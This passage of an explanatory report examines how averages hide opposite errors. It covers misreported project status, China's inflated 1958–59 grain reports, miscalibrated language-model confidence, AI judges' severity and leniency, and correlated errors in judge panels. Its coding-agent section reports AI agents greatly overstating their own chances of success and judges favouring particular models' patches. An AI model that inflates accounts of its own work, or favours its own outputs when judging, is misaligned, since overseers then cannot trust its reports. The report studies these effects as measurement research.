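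The one project without misreporting had demanding auditors too. They insisted on attending its monthly steering meetings, which angered the managers. Keil and colleagues suggest that this project differed because its staff had met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain. Such an agreement is sensible to try, but one project isn't enough to show that it works.

### China's grain reports, 1958–59

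The state's auditors at least suspected that reports were too optimistic. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialization and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in China in 1958, the leadership believed such reports and distrusted evidence that contradicted them.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) documents how local officials competed to inflate their reported grain yields to please Mao. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was probably about 200 million. The state took a share of the reported harvest, so inflated reports led it to take too much of the real one. Villagers hid grain to have enough to eat, so the same system produced large overstatements by officials and much smaller understatements by villages.

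A hypothetical village harvests 100 tonnes and hides 10, while its officials report 200. If the state claims 30% of the reported harvest, it demands 60 tonnes and leaves the village with 40. An honest report would have left it with 70. Collectors can find only 90 tonnes, so leaders who believe the official figure conclude that the villagers are hiding the other 110.

A search then finds the hidden 10 tonnes. It would have found hidden grain whether the harvest was 200 tonnes or 100, so the discovery is very little evidence of which figure is right, even though it seems to confirm the higher one. The test is whether the search ever finds the remaining 100 tonnes. In Guangdong province, the party secretary Zhao Ziyang led a campaign that reportedly found a million tonnes of concealed grain, which strengthened Mao's belief that peasants were holding back. The leadership treated starving districts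 that needed relief as if they were cheating the state.

Averaging these opposite errors would not have given the right total. The midpoint between the officials' 200 tonnes and the visible 90 is 145, nearly 50% more than the real harvest. The errors were also not independent, because officials' inflated reports gave villagers a stronger reason to hide grain. As with the state's IT projects, each side's behavior confirmed the other's suspicions, but here the people who made the false reports were mostly not the ones who suffered for them.

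Honest reporting also became more dangerous after the summer of 1959, when the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap at a party meeting. Mao removed Peng and began a new campaign against "rightists", and an official who reported a poor harvest risked being taken for one.

The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* puts the deaths from starvation at about thirty million, roughly one in twenty Chinese, though estimates vary widely. Historians also blame the weak incentives of collective farming, which reduced the harvest, so false reports explain only part of the disaster. But they help explain why it lasted so long. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, Mao didn't receive a frank report on mass starvation in the Xinyang region until October 1960. Within a month, investigators were in the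 provinces counting the dead, and by early 1961 the government had reversed its policies and was importing grain.

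## Confidence reports from language models

Researchers can check a language model's confidence more easily than a manager's status report, because they can ask the model thousands of questions with known answers. If a model gave a reliable probability that each answer was correct, users would know which answers to double-check. In practice, the probabilities are too high for some models and questions and too low for others, although a few tests have found only overconfidence.

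### Stated and computed confidence

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, which works with any model that can follow the instruction. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions and give their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a random guess among four options.

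The alternative is to compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose that, after a question, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.10, "C" 0.06 and "D" 0.04, and spreads the remaining 0.50 over tokens that aren't answers. The researcher rescales the four answers' probabilities to add up to 1, so the model's confidence in A is 60%. Companies often don't release these token probabilities for their best models.

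Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on three models. The computed figures tended to be higher, and the stated ones were usually slightly better calibrated. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the answer token will almost certainly be "C", whether or not C is right.

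A model's stated confidence depends on how the question is put. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

Researchers score these figures as they would human forecasts, usually with ECE or the Brier score, but they also need a rule for refusals. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would improve the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems in one of their sets.

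### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues report that their 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. If every question counts equally, the paper's detailed results imply about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which is the same gap of 9 points. That gap combines overconfidence and underconfidence. The table gives average signed errors, in percentage points, for all 11 models and for three of them.

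| Question set | Share right | All models | GPT-o3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic problems) | 59% | +25 | −15 | +50 | +55 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 52% | +17 | +2 | +24 | +19 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | +10 | −3 | +8 | +17 |
| LifeEval (length of life) | 53% | +7 | 0 | +5 | +11 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | −5 | −15 | −5 | +3 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 94% | −12 | −22 | −14 | +2 |

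The overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions. On a test with one LSAT-AR logic problem for every two SAT-EN reading questions, the 11 models would look almost perfectly calibrated, with average confidence within half a point of average accuracy. Their confidence would still be 25 points too high on the logic problems and 12 points too low on the reading questions.

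Averaging over models hides just as much. On LSAT-AR, four models solved at least 95% of the problems and the other seven solved fewer than half. The seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Three of the four strong models reported confidence within 5 points of their accuracy, and GPT-o3 was underconfident by 15. With 86 problems, each model's accuracy is uncertain by several points, which is far too little to explain these differences.

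The HaluEval result is harder to interpret. The models judged answers they hadn't written, about half of which were deliberately false, but the prompt described the answers as the models' own. Given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, this wording may have raised the models' confidence.

### A test with known difficulty

In studies of people, some of the hard-easy effect is an artifact of sorting questions by how many people happened to get them right. LifeEval, designed by Michael and colleagues, avoids this problem. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so luck doesn't affect the score, and the researchers can make a question easier by widening the range.

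When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest version and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest, because their confidence rose less than their probability of being right as the questions got easier.

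Michael and colleagues used a slope to measure how each model's confidence changes with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it barely changes. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of about 80%. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

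GPT-4o's overall error on LifeEval was only +5 points, but that average masks larger errors in opposite directions. With a slope of 0.60, the fitted line implies that the model would be about 33 points overconfident on a question where the best possible guess has a 10% chance of being right, and about 16 points underconfident where the best guess has a 92% chance.

Some models may have done well because they had seen the life tables in training. A separate AI judge found strong signs of this in half of GPT-o3's responses and about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's, and that model's slope was only 0.18, so memorized tables can't be the whole explanation. The hard-easy pattern also remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no sign of the tables.

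### Models that lean in opposite directions

Newer models also differ in the direction of their errors. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on the spatial and quotation questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Many models reported 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but guessed right more often than that.

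In a test from September 2026, opposite errors cancelled out unusually neatly. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models to read values from pictures of charts and tables and do simple reasoning with them.

| Model | Share right | Average confidence | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
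| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |
| Average | 94.0% | 92.9% | −1.1 |

The average error is about one point, mainly because one model's overconfidence offsets the underconfidence of three others. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same confidence, but Gemini was wrong about five times as often. The quiz was small, with 34 questions in three variants each, so one misread chart could count against a model three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the best-calibrated models in ConfidenceBench, which suggests that its overconfidence here comes more from these charts than from a general tendency.

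Even if a model's confidence erred in the same direction on every task, subtracting its usual error would correct the average but might not help a user find the wrong answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether six leading models could guess a writer's age, found large and reliable differences in average confidence between models. But for five of the six, confidence was no higher, and sometimes lower, on right answers than on wrong ones, so a confidence figure on that task mostly reflected which model had produced it.

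Training may explain some of these differences. The same paper cites Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while models trained to earn rewards tend to become overconfident. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers may prefer confident ones, and that training on their ratings therefore raises models' confidence. Neither explains Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence.

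### Tests that found only overconfidence

The evidence for opposite errors is weaker for questions about the future. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the questions were settled after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Share right | Average confidence | Signed error, in points |
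|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 |

The average error is +11.4 points, and every model errs in that direction. The average alone correctly shows that these models were too confident, but not that Qwen3-235B's error was more than three times Claude's. With 300 questions, the standard error of each model's accuracy is nearly 3 points, so Claude's overconfidence could be due to chance, but the other four models' gaps are too large for that.

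Nel also reports ECE figures that make the models look much worse, but these are probably inflated. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 for 299 of the 300 questions but answered "yes" only 69 times, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer. When it answered "no" with 95% confidence, the ECE calculation counted this as a 95% forecast of "yes". Three other models seem to have done the same on many questions, while Claude mostly followed the instruction.

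This weakens Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, which relies on GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395, the highest of the five. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had better Brier scores with medium or high reasoning effort than with low. The averages in the table are safer, because they treat a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no".

Errors in one direction still occur as of late 2026. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of settling each one. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. The model kept only problems to which it gave at least a 50% chance, which favors overestimates, but selection alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

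### Finding groups that nobody has labeled

All of these comparisons use groups the researcher already knew about, such as models or question sets. Opposite errors are harder to find when the groups are unknown, as they would be if nobody had recorded which answers came from which of the two groups that both claimed 70% but were right 50% and 90% of the time. Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar developed a method for this case in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*.

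Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method aims to estimate what they call the miscalibration field, which gives the model's error for every possible question. Here, that error is the model's confidence minus its true chance of being right, so overconfidence is positive. Their paper uses the opposite sign because they subtract confidence from the outcome.

A single answer reveals very little about the field. If a model is 70% confident, its error is −30 points when it is right and +70 when it is wrong, even if 70% was the right figure. An estimate has to average over many similar questions, but grouping them by subject helps only if the errors vary by subject.

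Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small neural network to learn which questions belong together. Its input is the long list of numbers that makes up the language model's internal state after processing a question, and its output is the question's position on a kind of map. The estimated error at any point on the map is a weighted average of the errors of the questions around it, with closer questions counting more. Training adjusts the positions to make the squares of these local averages as large as possible.

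The two 70% groups show why this works. If the map separates them, the local average errors are +20 and −20 points, and the average squared estimate is 0.04, which is the grouping loss. The estimate would be zero if the map mixed them evenly, because the errors would cancel everywhere.

But a useless map could score even higher by placing every question far from all the others. Each local average would then be the error on one answer, and the average of their squares would be 0.21, the entire Brier score, most of which is luck. The training therefore penalizes the map wherever a question has too few close neighbors, with the threshold set at roughly the equivalent of 20 questions at the same spot.

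Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used 80% of the questions to learn the map and 10% to choose settings such as how far the averaging reaches. They chose these settings by checking whether the estimated errors improved the Brier score on questions the map had not been trained on. They kept the last 10% for the final test.

They first tried the method on 10,000 invented cases in three clusters, where they knew the true errors. When the stated probability was 50%, the true probability was 27% in one cluster, 50% in another and 73% in the third. These errors largely canceled, so the pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The method was not given the cluster labels, but its estimates of the errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

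The method also worked on errors that rose and fell gradually instead of forming clusters, but less well when the errors were small and changed direction quickly. When the errors were smallest, the automatically chosen settings sometimes did much worse than the best settings, with a correlation 0.56 lower in the worst case. If the method finds no hidden groups, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

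### What the method found in real models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 models from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four benchmarks. These were small base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model's confidence came from its token probabilities. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain academic questions, MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, and HH-RLHF requires the model to predict which of two responses people preferred.

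For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they picked out two regions of questions, one where the map showed overconfidence of at least 5 points and one where it showed underconfidence of at least 5 points. They measured each region's calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse region's error was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole benchmark. Seven of these were on HH-RLHF, six on MMLU, three on MedMCQA and two on MMLU-Pro. The worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

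Errors varied most for the Qwen3 models on HH-RLHF and the Llama models on MMLU. In other combinations of model and dataset, the models were overconfident almost everywhere. On MedMCQA, pooling hid almost nothing for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, whose error in the worse regions exceeded the pooled figure by less than 0.005.

A region's error can exceed the pooled error even when no opposite errors canceled. If a model is overconfident by 5 points on half the questions and by 25 on the other half, its pooled error is 15 points, 10 less than the error on the worse half. The 18 combinations therefore include cases of both uneven overconfidence and cancellation. One combination, Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro, depends on a region with only about eight test questions.

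On HH-RLHF, the direction of the error also has a different meaning, because the confidence figure is the probability that people preferred the first response. Suppose a model gives the first response a 90% chance in one case and a 10% chance in another, when the true chances are 70% and 30%. The model is too sure of its choice both times, but the method records one overstatement and one understatement. The paper's most dramatic example, Qwen3-8B, comes from this benchmark, so it is weaker evidence of underconfidence than it appears.

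Because the method searches for bad regions, it might find them by chance. To check for this in six combinations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes used for training and repeated the whole process 20 times. They still tested the worse region on real test data. This table gives results for three of the six combinations.

| Combination | Extra error in the worse region | After shuffling |
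|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on MedMCQA | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real result was larger than the shuffled result in all six, so the method detects more than noise. But shuffling still produced nearly half of the Qwen3-8B figure, and the uncorrected figures probably overstate how much the pooled results hide. Runs with different random starting points agreed on the direction of the error for about 79–91% of questions.

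### Correcting confidence locally

Once the map is ready, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar can use it to correct the model's confidence, lowering it where the map shows overconfidence and raising it where the map shows underconfidence. They compared this correction with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which use only the confidence figure.

Those two methods improved calibration over all the questions, but their effect on the overconfident and underconfident regions was less consistent, and they often made confidence worse on questions where it had been about right. Averaged over the 12 models, local correction reduced the error in both kinds of region and did little harm elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was greatest where the errors varied most. If a model is about equally overconfident on everything, the simpler methods are enough.

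Local correction needs many questions with known answers, and the data sets here had between 12,000 and 193,000. It also needs the model's internal state, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. The results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. In several families, errors varied more from question to question as models got larger, but these results can't show whether the trend continues beyond that size.

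### A small average with one large error in it

A pooled figure can also look good because a badly misjudged group is small. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied a program that watches an AI agent work on a software problem and predicts whether the agent will succeed. Testers can use the prediction to stop the run early and save money. The confidence is the program's, not the agent's. Cao tested the program on each of ten agents after training it only on the other nine.

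The program made 2,465 predictions of success with an average confidence of 96.6%, and 94.6% of them were right, an error of about 2 points. Nearly all of this pooled error comes from one agent, GPT-5 mini. The program's confidence in its 235 predictions for GPT-5 mini was about 97%, but only 78% of them were right. The error on the other nine agents averages about 0.2 points.

Some of these errors arise because agents differ in how often they succeed. Cao adjusted for this using each agent's actual success rate, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. The pooled errors were then 1.7 points for predictions of success and 4.2 for predictions of failure. Three errors remained much larger: 14.2 points for GPT-5 mini's predictions of success, and 11.1 and 10.5 points for predictions of failure by Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, respectively.

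All three are overconfident, so the average hid their errors mainly by diluting them, not by cancelling them against underconfidence. The program makes a prediction only when it is at least 95% confident, so before the adjustment it could be underconfident by at most 5 points.

Cao found no sign of large differences among agents in general. When one version of the program judged two new agents, its errors for them typically differed by 2 points for success and 4 for failure. The errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the confidence threshold, but a second benchmark didn't confirm them. There, the program never predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and its 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were too few to show whether it was still overconfident.

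## Panels of AI models and AI judges

Cao's program monitored an agent at work and predicted whether the agent would succeed. More often, researchers wait for the finished answer and have another model, called an AI judge, grade it, because having people read thousands of answers is too slow and expensive. A lenient judge scores too high on average, and a severe judge scores too low.

### Lenient and severe judges

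Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change the correlation, so this common check on AI judges can't detect how harsh or lenient a judge is.

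These errors were mostly in the same direction. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human graders, so the average of all 12 would still be about 88 points too low. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that gave no information about their graders, so the correct baseline is uncertain. But on a set of English essays, each scored by two trained graders, every AI judge was harsher than the human graders.

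Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found opposite errors among AI judges. Ten models judged whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were right, using several prompts and levels of reasoning effort. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort were 93–98% accurate. But on the 124 answers where only a few combinations dissented, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, which may explain some of Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency. The answer key is also imperfect, because it treated any verdict shared by at least 90% of the combinations as correct.

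In another part of the study, the models rated how positive or negative sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average signed errors were typically 0.07 points, but their average absolute error was 0.37. Two older programs that rely on word lists had smaller average signed errors, 0.05 and 0.02, but larger errors on individual sentences, so anyone who chose a tool by its average signed error would have picked a less accurate one.

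### Two judges and two models

Suppose models A and B both deserve 7 out of 10. One judge scores 1 point too high and another scores 1 point too low.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 8 | 8 |
| Severe judge | 6 | 6 |
| Average if both judges grade both models | 7 | 7 |
| Result if the lenient judge grades only A and the severe judge only B | 8 | 6 |

The averages and the ranking are right if both judges grade every answer, but if each judge grades a different model, two equally good models appear 2 points apart.

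If each judge's bias is constant, the comparison between models is fair as long as the same judges grade everything, even if the judges' errors don't cancel out. For example, if the severe judge scored 3 points too low, both models would average 6, which is the wrong score but still a tie.

Excluding judges to prevent favoritism can break this condition. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses three judges but excludes any judge made by the same company as the model under test. Suppose the judges' biases are +1, 0 and −1. A model from the lenient judge's company loses that judge, so its average score is half a point too low, while a model from the severe judge's company averages half a point too high. Two equally good models would then score a full point apart. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that stronger models generally graded more conservatively, and it advises against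 mixing different judges' scores in one leaderboard.

The same problem arises when a company updates a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Sunkavalli's essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched versions between two years would see writing scores fall steeply even if the students wrote equally well.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Researchers in educational testing have long dealt with severe and lenient human graders, and one of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to AI models in this form:

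log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

P(k) is the probability that a judge gives a score of k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up to score k. Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τₖ are 0. A judge with a severity of 0 favors the higher score by odds of about 2.7 to 1, while a judge with a severity of 2 scoring the same answer favors the lower score by the same odds.

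The analyst looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. This works only if both judges grade some of the same answers, because any average difference on those answers must come from the judges. If the lenient judge grades only model A and the severe judge only model B, the analyst can't tell whether A scored higher because it is better or because its judge is more lenient.

Even then, the model can only compare judges with each other. If they all share a bias, it looks like a difference in the quality of what they are judging, and only an outside standard can reveal it. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine AI models on a scale for hateful comments that earlier researchers had built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person, so a panel of them would have had no opposite errors to cancel.

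Adjusting for an AI judge's severity removes only part of its error. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The judges' typical error fell only from 191 points to 160, because their errors also varied from essay to essay. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

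The judges' severity may also vary with essay quality. They scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Noise in the human scores would create the same pattern, as errors in payroll records do in earnings surveys. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human grader's scores and compared the AI judges' scores with the other grader's. The pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. Where the pattern is real, no single correction can be right for both weak and strong essays.

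Changing the judge can also reorder the answers, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes that no adjustment to the overall scale can then restore the old scores. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the Rasch model to remove severity from ratings of 1,600 news summaries. For 17 AI judges, the remaining disagreements were largest on whether a summary was consistent with its source, while for the human raters they were largest on whether it was coherent.

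### Coding agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three AI agents. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro on 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%. Other agents running on the same model estimated each agent's chance of success. One group made its estimates before the work began, from only the task and the existing code. A second group reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and a third reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs first. None of them could see the test results.

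The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points, with the ECE in brackets.

| Estimate | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 (0.35) | +77 (0.77) | +37 (0.38) |
| After the work | +39 (0.42) | +55 (0.66) | +34 (0.37) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | +26 (0.30) | +40 (0.53) | +20 (0.24) |
| Average of before and after | +37 (0.37) | +66 (0.66) | +36 (0.36) |
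| Lower of before and after | +29 (0.32) | +54 (0.65) | +26 (0.31) |
| Higher of before and after | +44 (0.44) | +78 (0.78) | +46 (0.46) |

Averaging the two estimates helped little because both were far too high. Compared with using the review alone, taking the lower estimate cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but barely helped Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues explain that the more cautious estimate is usually correct. But almost any cautious estimate will look good when most attempts fail, and taking the lower estimate would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

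The lower estimates were also no better than the ordinary review at telling good patches from bad ones. Given one successful and one failed GPT patch, the ordinary review rated the successful one higher 58% of the time (guessing would score 50%). The figure was 57% for the lower estimate and 68% for the higher one, which had the best result for GPT but the worst calibration. With only 35 successes, these differences could easily be due to chance.

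Agents that monitored Claude's work were the one exception to the overconfidence. They put its chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points too low. But their confidence fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve than on the ones it failed, so the drop did not help predict failure.

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches, in a smaller test with a sample of 25.

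| | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT's average estimate | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini's average estimate | 91% | 72% |
| Average of the two judges | 82.5% | 61.5% |
| Success rate on the full 100 tasks | 35% | 22% |

Both judges favored GPT's patches over Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Averaging the judges therefore leaves a 21-point gap between the two sets, even though one judge preferred its own work and the other preferred its rival's. Some of that gap may be deserved, since GPT solved more tasks.

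Averaging would not have corrected the judges' overconfidence even if their preferences had been exactly opposite. A preference is the difference between two scores from the same judge, and both scores can be too high. If each judge had given its own patches 90% and the other's 70%, both models would have averaged 80%, more than twice the true success rate of either.

### How many independent votes a panel has

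A panel can also perform worse than expected because its members make mistakes on the same questions. Before the coding work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs as reviewers, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

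The formula for averaging a growing crowd shows the cost of shared mistakes. If all judges' errors have the same variance and every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, the average of n judges is as noisy as the average of this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

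A faulty answer key could also cause this, because every judge who answers correctly then appears to make the same mistake. Kohli's key was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the problem.

The number of effective votes doesn't show how accurate a panel is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels whose judges had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

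| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The first figure counts ties as wrong, and 13% of that panel's votes were ties. The three leading models made few mistakes, though they shared most of them. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

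Average correlation can hide errors in opposite directions. For example, three judges on a panel of five might always vote together and be wrong on half the questions, while the other two vote together and are wrong on the other half. Four pairs of judges then have a correlation of +1 and six have −1, for an average of −0.2. The formula gives this panel 25 effective votes. That number correctly reflects how little the share of judges who are wrong varies from question to question, but the trio wins every vote, so the majority is wrong half the time.

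Hossain and colleagues produced a milder version with real votes. They reversed the answer key on pairs where judges that tend to favor an answer because of its position had strongly backed the losing answer. The panel's effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

Shared errors also make differences between two systems look more certain than they are. In samples of 100 questions from one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes by ten judges as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time. Counting each question once reduced that rate to 52%.

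A panel doesn't always beat its best member. Kohli's best single judge roughly tied with the panel on one set of questions and clearly beat it on three others, though identifying that judge required the correct answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. They were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet together they outperformed each judge alone. Having models work together doesn't always improve results either. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) found that a single agent did best in 13 of 30 comparisons with teams built from the same small model.

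### Mean, median, minimum or adjusted score

The best way to combine scores depends on what kind of errors the judges make. In this example the true score is always 7, and the last column shows the average after subtracting each judge's usual error.

| Scores from three judges | Mean | Median | Minimum | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 (opposite biases) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 8, 8, 5 (two lenient, one very severe) | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
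| 8, 9, 10 (all lenient) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 7, 7, 0 (one judge malfunctions) | 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 4.7 |

Averaging scores lets judges' opposite errors cancel. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging judges from three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. But a single malfunction can badly distort a mean. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) report in *RoPoLL* that their smallest judge failed to produce a readable score in up to a third of cases on one benchmark. A typical system would record each of these failures as a zero.

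Acharya and colleagues recommend combining judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the judges' scores across all criteria. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, a three-judge panel's typical error was 1.18 with this method and about 1.45 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the original scores, the method increased the error by at most 6.4%. The mean did slightly better when the added errors were unbiased noise, so it is the better choice if ordinary noise is a greater concern than malfunctions.

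For yes-or-no verdicts, the median of three judges is the majority verdict. DLawBench uses the median because a mean of 0.67 matches no judge's verdict. Because the median follows the majority, it reflects any bias that most of the panel shares, as in the second row.

The panel's lowest estimate is useful when nearly every estimate is too high, as with the coding agents, or when overestimates do much more harm than underestimates. But it tends to fall as the panel grows, even if the estimates are unbiased, for the same reason that the highest of several honest grant estimates tends to be too high.

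Adjusting for severity is the only method in the table that corrects a bias all the judges share. It requires answers with trusted scores, and it fails when a judge's error changes from case to case. Kohli tried weighting judges by their past accuracy and inferring their error rates from their votes. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

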